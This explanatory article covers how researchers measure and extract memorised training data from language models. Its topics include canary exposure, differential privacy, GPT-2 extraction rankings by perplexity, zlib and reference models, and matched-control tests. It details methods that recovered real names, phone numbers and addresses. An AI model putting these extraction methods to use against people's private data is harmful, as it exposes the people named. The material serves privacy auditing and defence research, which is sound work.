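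Google's Smart Compose, the Gmail autocomplete feature, gave a much more reassuring result. The model had millions of parameters and was trained on billions of word sequences. Its canaries were five or seven words long, with the middle one or three words as the secret. Canaries planted once showed no sign of memorisation, and even one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. Three secret words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands allow an exposure of at least 40, so the canary was far from recoverable. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low values to the amount of training data, because the model was trained on each canary fewer times than a model that makes many passes over a small dataset.

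### Defences that failed and one that worked

Exposure did not depend on overfitting, so remedies for overfitting did little to reduce it. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced overfitting on a small sample of the data but left the canary's exposure unchanged. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, had no significant effect either. The canary still ranked first after quantisation, which reduced the precision of each parameter from 32 bits to 8.

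Differentially private training, which limits how much each example can influence an update and adds random noise, removed the signal. The ordinary model had an exposure of 31.0 and a test loss of 1.17. The private versions had exposures between 1.1 and 3.2, and an unmemorised canary would score 3.2 or more about one time in nine. Their test loss ranged from 1.26 with hardly any noise to 1.69 with the strongest guarantee. Surprisingly, the weakest settings worked almost as well as the strongest, even though their formal guarantee, with ε as high as a billion, was meaningless. One kind of canary may not have been sensitive enough to detect any memorisation that remained, and recent work gives some support for this.

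### Canaries in large models

All the networks in *The Secret Sharer* were small by current standards, and most were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Several of its findings still hold for transformers with billions of parameters. Wei and colleagues studied the Hubble models, whose training data includes texts planted between 1 and 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less strongly than models trained on 100 billion. This supports the explanation for Smart Compose. Increasing model size had the opposite effect, as the model with 8 billion parameters memorised texts after fewer copies than the one with 1 billion.

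The planted texts in Hubble include invented biographies, which are closer to real personal information than a bare number. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the tester supplied the rest of the text. It did much worse when given only the name. A low score can therefore mean that the tester used a poor prompt.

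Random canaries have turned out to be a weak test in fine-tuning. Panda et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed canaries that are easier to detect. In a model with half a billion parameters, a simple membership test detected 49.6% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of unplanted ones. The detection rate for earlier canaries was 4.2%.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of canary while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails. Some were strings of random tokens, some were real emails, and some were templates filled with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. Others were written by a language model at a high temperature, which made them odd but still recognisable as emails. The model-written canaries gave the strongest signals. Random strings did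 worse unless the researchers repeated them 30 times, because the fine-tuning method adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which had little capacity to store text unlike anything the model had been trained on. When the researchers updated all the parameters of a smaller model instead, it memorised the random strings too.

The choice of canary can decide whether a model passes an audit. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one model with a very small amount of privacy noise. They set a threshold for worrying leakage, equivalent to catching 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only model-written canaries revealed leakage above this threshold, so an auditor using random strings, templates or real emails would have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

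### Secrets that the model can copy

The text around a secret can matter more than how often the secret appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where each example has an input that the model reads and a target reply that it learns to produce. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, learned to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, and the target reply always contained the code. In one version of the training data, the input also contained the code. In the other, the researchers redacted it from the input.

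They then hid the code from the input and measured exposure, which could reach at most 13.29. Median exposure reached that maximum by 16 appearances when the code had been redacted during training, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when it had been visible. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy from the input, and when the researchers put in a different code, it reproduced the new one every time. Experiments with models that read screenshots showed the same difference. If the input displayed the code in a disguised form, such as binary, exposure usually fell in between.

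This fits how training works, since a code that the model can already predict by copying produces little loss, so training does little to store it. It also suggests which real records are most at risk in fine-tuning. A reply that repeats an account number from the customer's message should cause little memorisation of the number, while a number that the reply adds from a company database may be memorised after a few repetitions. The first mention of a number in pre-training would not be protected in this way, because the model has to predict every token and has nothing to copy from. An auditor can also make the opposite error by including the secret in the test prompt and mistaking copying for memorisation.

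Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the earlier result, that models remember late examples best, can depend on the learning rate (the size of each training step). When each canary appeared eight times and the learning rate stayed constant, median exposure rose from 3.68 for canaries in the first fifth of training to 13.29 for those in the last. When the learning rate shrank towards zero as training ended, a schedule many developers use, median exposure fell from 8.76 for early canaries to 1.32 for late ones, presumably because the last steps were too small to store much.

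### Do planted secrets represent real ones?

Random strings that nobody planted provide the best evidence that canary results are not an artefact. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) point out that web pages and code are full of cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, so these work like canaries in models that have already finished training. They compared identifiers from the training data of Pythia 12B with newly generated ones. For identifiers from GitHub, the real string had the lower loss in about 72% of comparisons, against 51% for identifiers from a part of GitHub the model had never seen. For those from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the figure was 50%, which is what chance would produce. So models do memorise incidental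 random strings, but the rate in one source is a poor guide to the rate in another. The generated strings must also match the format of the real ones exactly, because even using the wrong letter case creates a false signal of membership.

Canaries can also affect one another. In the bank experiment, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but the median rose to the maximum when others appeared more often. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) also treats interference between canaries as a limit on audits that rely on a single training run. Wei and colleagues found hardly any interference between different types of planted text, but their planted text made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens. The canaries of Mitchell and colleagues, at ten copies each, replaced 6.4% of the fine-tuning data. An exposure measured among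 thousands of canaries may not apply to a single real secret in ordinary data.

These problems affect comparisons less than absolute figures. If two training methods receive the same canaries in the same positions and one yields an exposure of 30 and the other 2, the tester has good reason to prefer the second. Neither figure gives the probability that a customer's address will leak. Schwarzschild and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that kind of conclusion from their results, and add that facts about a person may behave quite differently from codes.

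Some private text does not resemble a canary. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) studied models that use records of a person's past movements to predict where they will go next. A random number is useless for this task, so any preference for it is a sign of memorisation. Someone's daily route from home to a clinic is private, but it is also what the model is supposed to learn from. When Kouam and colleagues compared each person's route with realistic routes of people with similar habits, they found strong signs of memorisation for up to 85% of the routes in some settings. These measurements did not correlate with the models' exposure scores for planted secrets. Language models have no exact equivalent, but a private message about an illness or a divorce is closer to the clinic route than to a nine-digit number, because most of its wording is predictable and there is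 no list of equally likely alternatives to rank it against.

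## How can low perplexity find private text that nobody was looking for?

The search that recovered planted numbers worked because the tester knew the format and lacked only the digits. Someone looking for private text that a finished model has memorised usually has no format to start from. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), who worked on the GPT-2 study, explain in their plain-language account, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, that this made their task harder than measuring a planted secret. They couldn't tell in advance whether the memorised text would be credit card numbers, passages from books or code.

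In 2020, Carlini and colleagues looked for memorised text by generating a very large amount of text with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ranked the samples by how likely each was to be memorised and read the ones at the top. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but later studies still generate samples and then rank them. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly to limit harm, since OpenAI had released the model and its training text came from public web pages. OpenAI had not released the training dataset, so the researchers could not accidentally design a method that relied on it.

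### The first attempt

Carlini and colleagues began by generating 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document and used top-k sampling with k = 40. Then they sorted the samples by perplexity and looked at the lowest.

Some of the low-perplexity samples were memorised. GPT-2 reproduced the whole MIT software licence, the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live, and the Twitter handles or email addresses of some well-known people. But all the memorised text this search found had probably occurred many times in the training data. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines.

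Most of the false alarms were loops, such as "I love you" repeated to the end of the sample. Loops have low perplexity because perplexity is based on the average loss per token. Suppose the first eight tokens of a sample have a high loss of 4 each, and the model then repeats them for the remaining 248 tokens at a loss of 0.05 each. The average loss is (32 + 12.4) / 256, or about 0.17, and the perplexity is 1.19, even though the sample may contain nothing from any training document. Counting from 1 to 100 has low perplexity for a similar reason.

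The samples with the lowest perplexity were a mixture of loops, number sequences and boilerplate, which made a rare passage with somebody's address hard to pick out by perplexity alone. To find the memorised samples, the researchers needed to estimate how predictable each one would have been without memorisation.

### Getting more varied samples

They also changed how they generated text, because sampling from an empty prompt kept producing text from the same few documents. One new method started at a temperature of 10, which makes token selection nearly random, to encourage unusual openings. It then lowered the temperature to 1 over the first 20 tokens. If the temperature had stayed high, a model that had begun to reproduce a memorised passage would soon have generated a wrong token and departed from it.

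The other method gave the model five to ten tokens of real web text to continue. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whereas OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit. A few prompts may still have come from pages in the training data, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that this affected the results much because the prompts were so short.

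### Removing ordinary predictability

For the ranking step they tried four alternatives to raw perplexity.

The first method uses a reference model. Carlini and colleagues divided GPT-2's log-perplexity on each sample by that of a smaller GPT-2, with either 117 million or 345 million parameters. All the versions had the same training data, but the researchers expected the smaller ones to have less capacity to memorise rare passages. Both models give low perplexity to grammar, clichés, loops and counting, so these largely cancel out, as does a licence that both have memorised. Samples that have low perplexity only under the larger model move to the top of the ranking.

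A smaller model is an imperfect reference because it predicts nearly everything a little worse, so only an unusually large gap between the two models is informative. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post about the study, describes the better reference as an equally accurate model that lacks confidence in the same text. Stronger membership tests train many reference models instead of using one existing model.

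The ranking of samples can also change depending on whether the ratio uses perplexities or their logarithms. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, divide the perplexities and call the result calibrated perplexity. Suppose one sample has a perplexity of 1.1 under the large model and 1.5 under the reference, and another has 10 and 20. Dividing perplexities gives 0.73 and 0.5, so the second sample looks more suspicious. Dividing log-perplexities gives 0.24 and 0.77, which reverses the order. Using logarithms suits a search for extractable passages because it favours text that the model can nearly reproduce.

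Huang, Gupta and colleagues applied their ratio to a small GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails. They prompted it with phrases that often come before contact details, such as "Please call us at". The 1,000 top-ranked outputs contained 28 phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from the emails. The same model without the fine-tuning produced none of them, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have guessed them by chance.

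The second alternative replaces the reference model with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. It shortens a text by replacing any string that has already occurred in it with a short pointer back, and by giving common characters shorter codes. The compressed size therefore shows how repetitive the text is. The score is

zlib score = log-perplexity / compressed size in bits

and a lower score is more suspicious. Here is how it treats three samples of 256 tokens, with invented figures:

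| Sample | Perplexity | Log-perplexity | Compressed size | Log-perplexity per 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence, repeated | 1.5 | 0.405 | 200 bits | 2.03 |
| A page of names, addresses and phone numbers | 1.5 | 0.405 | 4,800 bits | 0.08 |
| A news story the model made up | 12 | 2.485 | 4,800 bits | 0.52 |

Perplexity alone cannot separate the first two samples. The ratio puts the contact details first and drops the loop to last place, behind the made-up news story. To draw level with the contact details, the loop would need a perplexity below 1.02. (The formula divides a per-token average by a total, so it is fair only between samples of similar length, as these were.)

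However, zlib compresses each sample using only the text in that sample. It can detect that a sentence repeats there, but not that a licence appears on thousands of web pages, so licences and well-known news headlines stay near the top of a zlib ranking.

For the third alternative, the researchers converted the sample to lower case and divided its original perplexity by the new one. The same model scores the same words both times, so the predictability of the wording mostly cancels out, leaving the effect of the exact capitalisation. A model that has memorised an error log full of capitals will predict the lower-case version much less well. But a sample with no capitals always has a ratio of 1, so this test would miss an email address written in lower case.

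The last alternative uses no baseline. Carlini and colleagues calculated the perplexity of every run of 50 consecutive tokens in a sample and kept the lowest value. This catches a memorised passage inside otherwise new text. If 50 of the 256 tokens have a loss of 0.02 and the other 206 have a loss of 3, the perplexity of the whole sample is about 11, which would not stand out, while the memorised window scores 1.02. However, 50 tokens of repetitive text would score just as low.

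### How well each ranking worked

Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each in a different way, and ranked each set in six ways (raw perplexity, two reference models, zlib, lower case and the window). For each of the 18 combinations, they removed near-duplicates and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000, favouring the highest ranks so that about half came from the top 250. This gave 1,800 candidates.

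One of four researchers then searched the web for each candidate and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part of it matched a page exactly. Since text can be on the web without having been in the training data, OpenAI also checked the candidates against GPT-2's actual dataset. These are the numbers confirmed out of each 100:

| Ranking | No prompt | Falling temperature | Web-text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
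| Raw perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the 117-million model | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the 345-million model | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

The entries add up to 734, but some samples appear on several lists. Counting each sample once leaves 604 distinct memorised samples, of which 191 came from generation without a prompt, 140 from sampling with a falling temperature and 273 from web-text prompts.

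Every alternative had a higher hit rate than raw perplexity for every way of generating text, and zlib's was always the highest. But the zlib ranking mostly turned up common material, and found only one sample in the "high entropy" category, which covers random identifiers and encoded data. The two reference models found 13 and 10 such samples, even though fewer of their candidates were memorised. Someone looking for rare records would therefore do better with the reference models, despite the extra false positives.

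These comparisons help because the samples cover different subjects and so vary in predictability. They add almost nothing when every candidate continues the same text. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first half of passages that occur once in its training data, generated 20 continuations of each, and tested whether the top-ranked one was correct. Ranking by plain likelihood picked the correct continuation for 50.8% of the passages, compared with 50.1% for zlib and 43.7% for lower case. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) also reports only a marginal gain from zlib in a similar test, even though the true continuation did not always have the lowest perplexity.

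### What GPT-2 had memorised

Most of the 604 samples were harmless. The largest categories were news (109 samples), logs and error reports (79), licences and copyright notices (54), lists of things such as games or countries (54), and forum or wiki entries (53). A sample could belong to more than one category.

Forty-six samples named individuals, not counting people mentioned in news stories. Thirty-two contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private people. Wallace and colleagues report that about 13% of memorised samples contained names or contact details. The man whose address and phone number GPT-2 reproduced had his details on just six web pages.

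Some samples combined pieces of real text into something false. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news story about a woman's real murder but said the killer was a man who had been murdered in an unrelated case. Another was an invented chat about transgender rights between two real users. Their usernames appeared on only two web pages, both leaked chat logs from a harassment campaign. Outputs like these can harm the people named more than an accurate recitation would, and a reader cannot tell which parts are true.

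GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, because deleting a page does not change a model already trained on it.

### Text from a single document

A memorised phone number is more worrying if it was on one web page than if it was on thousands. Carlini and colleagues express this with the term k-eidetic memorisation, after eidetic (photographic) memory. A string is k-eidetic memorised if it meets both of these conditions:

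- someone can extract it from the model
- at most k documents in the training data contain it

A smaller k means the text was less widely published. The value is 1 for a string from a single page and in the thousands for a licence.

The researchers found several strings with k = 1, including the usernames of six people in one chat log and a 128-bit random identifier. A web search found the identifier on three pages, only one of which was in the training data. Nobody could guess such an identifier, so its appearance in the output is very strong evidence of memorisation.

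However, k counts documents, not occurrences. The longest random string the study found with k = 1 had 87 characters and occurred ten times in its one document, so GPT-2 trained on it roughly 120 times over about twelve passes through the data. Carlini writes that most of the personal information the study traced to a single document was repeated within that document. Email can easily produce such repetition because replies quote earlier messages. The study found web addresses from one document of leaked political emails, where an address typed once could occur dozens of times.

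One document allowed a more systematic test because it listed Reddit links, each containing a six-character random code, and repeated some far more often than others. Carlini and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-2 the start of each link they tested and generated 10,000 continuations from each model. The largest model produced all ten tested links that occurred at least 33 times, but neither of the two that occurred 17 times nor the one that occurred 8 times. The middle model produced four of those ten, and four more when the researchers supplied the random code and used a more thorough search. The smallest produced none without that help and only one with it, a link that occurred 359 times.

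This was a single page with 13 links, so 33 is not a general threshold. But it shows that text found in only one document can still appear many times in the training data. A person whose number is repeated in the footer of one long page may be at more risk than someone whose number appears once on each of several pages.

### What 604 out of 1,800 measures

Of the 1,800 highly ranked candidates, 604 (about 34%) turned out to be memorised, and the best combination reached 67%. The researchers had selected these candidates because they looked memorised, so the figures do not show how much of GPT-2's output was copied. They also do not give the method's error rate on text in general, which would require testing it on comparable text that was not in the training data.

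The study found memorised text in at least 604 of the 600,000 GPT-2 samples, or 0.1%. The researchers checked only 0.3% of the samples and call the 0.1% figure "an extremely loose lower bound". Memorised text can also appear without any attack. The researchers found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3, a later model, could write.

The count is an even worse measure of how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorised. If every token in all 604 samples had been copied, the copied text would total roughly 600 kilobytes, or 0.0015% of the 40 gigabytes of training text. But a model produces some memorised text only after the right prompt. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Among the samples generated from web-text prompts, none of the 273 memorised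 passages reliably reappeared when the researchers reused the original short prompt, but nearly all returned when they supplied all the text that had come before the passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with text from its own training data and estimated that it had memorised at least 1% of that data.

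The main limit on the 2020 count was the time it took to check samples by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) removed this limit by automatically matching outputs against nine terabytes of web text. They generated a billion tokens from the same GPT-2 model, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia, and looked for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. About 0.135% of the tokens belonged to such matches, which contained 165,628 different 50-token strings. They estimated by extrapolation that further sampling would bring the total to at least 692,314. These strings can overlap, so the number of separate passages is smaller. They conclude that the earlier attack had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify.

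If the whole training dataset is public, nobody needs to rank the samples. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared every output of three open models with the models' training data. In three of the four pairings of model and dataset they tested, generating without a prompt reproduced about as much training text as prompting with the openings of training documents, or more. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates, much like what the first GPT-2 ranking had turned up. The researchers used zlib only to discard loops of symbols.

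Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually still have to infer which outputs are memorised. *WildTrace* (2026), which compares methods for detecting training data, still includes raw perplexity, the zlib ratio and reference models.

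## When does low perplexity show only that text is ordinary?

In the GPT-2 study, even the best combination of sampling and ranking produced about one unconfirmed sample for every two memorised ones. Such false alarms happen because text that isn't memorised can also have low perplexity, either because it is easy for anyone to predict or because the model is copying it from the prompt. An investigator cannot tell from perplexity alone whether a fifty-token passage that scores 1.05 is a memorised letter, a list of even numbers or a paragraph that the user pasted into the prompt.

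### Confident output with no match in the training data

Low perplexity is a reliable sign of memorisation only if most low-perplexity output can be traced to a training document. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested this in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They prompted the model with short excerpts from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They then selected stretches of output where every token had a probability of at least 0.9, which means a perplexity of at most 1.11. They split these stretches into overlapping six-token windows and searched for each window in the Pile, the public dataset Pythia was trained on.

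Of the 4,701 windows, 59% had no exact match. The share ran from 33% for drugs to 75% for nuclear physics. (The paper's text gives a range of 30% to 60%, but three of the four subjects exceed 60% in its own counts.)

The true share without a source may be lower. The search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some verbatim copies, and an exact search always misses near-duplicates. But a match is weak evidence of memorisation. A six-token match can be a stock phrase, and half of the drug windows occurred more than 50 times in the Pile. About 21% of all windows repeated part of the prompt, and because the prompts came from the Pile, copying one could produce a match without any memorisation.

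Sampling settings can also affect perplexity. Wuhrmann and colleagues calculated their probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. For example, a token with a probability of 0.82 and only one alternative rises to 0.9. When they lowered the temperature to 0.2 for the genetics prompts, the number of low-perplexity windows grew from 1,337 to 8,787, even though the model had memorised the same text in both runs. The share of windows with a match barely changed (36% and 33%). Anyone using perplexity to look for memorisation should therefore compute it from the unadjusted probabilities, or at least use the same settings throughout.

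### Copying from the prompt

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of these entries and for 70.6% of another 3,000 written after its training data ended. A researcher who had tested only the first group might have reported a 70% extraction rate.

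Copying from the prompt can also affect serious methods. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of it on Llama 2 13B, accepting a prompt if it brought the perplexity of the text down to about 1.11. The search succeeded for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may well have memorised. It also succeeded for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt it found for Brunson's remark looked like gibberish but contained several of his words, and at 22 tokens it was one token shorter than the remark.

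### When the ranking stops working, or reverses

How well perplexity predicts memorisation can depend on how often a text is duplicated in the training data. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied which training sequences the Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens, given the 32 tokens before. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the difference in perplexity between sequences it reproduced and those it did not was greatest for sequences with six copies. For heavily duplicated sequences, the two groups had nearly identical perplexities, so perplexity no longer helped predict which ones the model would reproduce.

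This result depends on a strict definition of memorisation. If a model reproduces a software licence perfectly except for one version number, the licence counts as not memorised, although its perplexity will be very low. The result therefore shows that perplexity cannot distinguish perfect from imperfect reproduction of common text. This matters less for privacy, because a private address is much more likely to have a handful of copies than thousands.

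Prashanth and colleagues also separate out sequences that follow a template, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising hexadecimal numbers. Their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, completed these almost as well as the largest, which helps explain why comparison with a smaller model removes many such false alarms. Sequences that were neither templated nor heavily duplicated made up only 4.5% of what the smallest model reproduced and 11.3% of what the largest reproduced.

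*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated DNA matching the training data tended to have higher perplexity than the rest. The study used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which predicts DNA one letter at a time. Given 300-letter prefixes, the model generated 5,000 more letters by greedy decoding. Of 8,049 valid continuations, 147 matched a stretch of at least 500 letters in the training data that the researchers searched. Those 147 had a median perplexity of 1.079, compared with 1.008 for the others. When the researchers picked the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs, none matched, and 26 were repetitive or otherwise too simple to pass their complexity checks. GPT-2 produces similarly repetitive output when it writes "I love you" over and over until it reaches its length limit.

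On a larger set of 11,100 outcomes, Mao and colleagues looked for the best perplexity cut-off above which to call a continuation extracted. The rule selected 841 outcomes, of which 16 (1.9%) were real extractions, against 0.35% in the whole set. This does not mean that high perplexity indicates memorisation. They chose the cut-off on the same data they tested it on. Their definition of a real extraction also excluded repetitive sequences, which have the lowest perplexity, so part of the advantage came from the definition itself. This reversal of the expected pattern shows how badly raw perplexity can do where repetition is common, and why an investigator needs to know what the score would be without memorisation.

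### Comparing with text the model has not seen

The zlib and smaller-model ratios estimate that ordinary score indirectly. Cooper and colleagues measure it on real text that the model cannot have memorised, using what they call a matched comparison. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose controls, which are texts known to be absent from the training data but otherwise like the text under test (the candidate) in source, format and length.
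2. Score the candidate and every control in exactly the same way, with the same model, the same kind of prompt and the same decoding settings.
3. Choose a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may call an unseen text memorised.
4. Claim memorisation only if the candidate scores higher than the controls allow at that rate.

The score is usually the probability of the suffix given its prefix, which ranks suffixes of equal length in the same order as perplexity. With N controls, the result is a number called a conformal p-value:

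p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose an investigator compares a candidate with a perplexity of 1.30 against 99 controls. Three controls have lower perplexities (1.21, 1.26 and 1.29), and the other 96 have higher ones. Then p = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04. If the investigator chose a false-positive rate of 5%, the candidate passes and the investigator may claim memorisation. At 1% it fails, because p = 0.01 requires a perplexity lower than those of all 99 controls. The smallest possible p with 99 controls is 0.01, so a claim at 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

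The reasoning is the same as for planted secrets, where the tester ranks the secret among its alternatives. If the candidate were unseen text like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5%, whatever the distribution of scores. The formula counts ties against the candidate, which can only make false claims rarer.

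Comparing the candidate with controls also accounts for copying and easy text. An instruction to repeat a sentence raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's, so the candidate gains no advantage. Loops give it no advantage either, provided that the controls loop too. An investigator who tries ten prompts on the candidate and keeps the best result has to do the same for every control.

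However, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of controls that the investigator might have drawn, and any one set may be unusually hard or easy to predict. With 99 controls and a target of 5%, the actual false-positive rate will be between roughly 2% and 10% for 95% of possible sets. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues give a range of 0.03% to 0.2%.

The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. Suppose someone screens 100,000 generated passages, of which 50 are memorised. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test will flag about 100 of the others, so most of the passages it flags could be false positives even if it catches all 50. Keeping the risk of even one false claim below 5% takes many more controls. For 5,000 candidates, the simplest correction requires 99,999 controls.

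A failed test does not clear the model either, since a different prompt might reveal the passage.

### What the comparison found on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix, and the model tried to continue it by greedy decoding:

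| Length of suffix | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can support. It equals the number of controls the model reproduced, plus one, all divided by 5,001. Ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions at ten tokens, but almost none at fifty. The model reproduced only one fifty-token control, and that control's text was older than the entry, so the model had probably trained on it.

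Cooper and colleagues scored each suffix by its probability under top-k sampling (k = 40) instead of by greedy decoding, which let them set a threshold for any false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a fifty-token suffix needed only 0.0000089. These thresholds correspond to perplexities of about 1.005 and 1.26. A perplexity of 1.1 would therefore be good evidence of memorisation for fifty tokens of Wikipedia but almost none for ten. So no single cut-off can work for all lengths, let alone for all kinds of text.

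The test also detected more memorisation in longer suffixes, even though the model reproduced fewer of them. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test detected memorisation in 2.64% of fifty-token suffixes and 1.06% of ten-token ones.

Larger models predict all text better, so a rise in low scores with model size might have nothing to do with memorisation. Cooper and colleagues ran the same candidates and controls through three sizes of OLMo 2, this time sampling from the unadjusted probabilities. The controls accounted for the general improvement in prediction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of fifty-token suffixes that the test attributed to memorisation still rose from 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 11.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

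Twelve of the 5,000 control passages were contaminated with text from before 2024. Removing them raised the measured memorisation rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%, because they had pushed the threshold up. This kind of contamination hides real memorisation but does not create false claims of it.

### Why phone numbers are the hard case

A ten-digit phone number is at most about ten tokens long, so the ten-token results suggest that it would be hard to show that a model has memorised one. The results are worse at even shorter lengths, because a short text gives a model few chances to produce something that good guessing wouldn't explain. Given the prefix, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next token for 65% of members, but also for 58% of non-members.

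But how easy a text is to guess depends on its content as well as its length. There may be only one sensible way to continue an encyclopaedia passage for ten tokens, while a string of ten random digits has ten billion possible values. If a model gives each digit of someone's ten-digit number a probability of 0.5, the whole number has a probability of about 0.001 and a perplexity of 2. That probability is far below the 0.95 threshold for ten-token Wikipedia suffixes, but it is nearly ten million times higher than that of a blind guess.

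To test whether a model has memorised a phone number, the right controls are other numbers in the same format, placed in the same sentence, much as Rossi and colleagues used freshly generated hashes to test for memorised ones. With 9,999 controls, the p-value can go as low as 0.0001. These controls take almost no effort to produce, whereas testing a paragraph requires finding comparable writing that the model has not seen.

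Real personal information is less random than it looks. The town often determines the area code. If an office's phone numbers differ only in their last four digits, a model that can predict the shared digits has 10,000 possibilities left, and controls with ten random digits would make a lucky guess look like memorisation. The controls need to share every part of the number that the model could predict without having memorised it.

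A model can assign low perplexity to a correct email address that it hasn't memorised. If a company builds every address from first name, last name and company name, a model that has learned the pattern can produce the correct address of an employee who never appeared in its training data. This may make no difference to the employee, whose address a stranger now has, but deleting the employee's records from the training data would not stop the model from guessing it.

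### Can a model recite text that it was never trained on?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, challenge the inference that text a model reproduces verbatim must have been in its training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. It produced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences.

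In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, none of which appeared verbatim in its training data. This figure may be higher than in the original experiment because the larger dataset could contain more altered copies.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on corrupted versions of texts too recent to have been in their training data. One target was a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Even when random tokens replaced about half the tokens in each version, a model with only half a billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly. Many models also learned to do this from versions with letters randomly switched between upper and lower case, although that can change nearly every token.

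Liu and colleagues conclude that counting overlapping runs of tokens is a poor way to define membership. Cooper and colleagues argue that this does not make extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation. They count near-duplicates as members, so a passage is still a member after only its exact copies are deleted, and a model that reproduces it has still memorised it.

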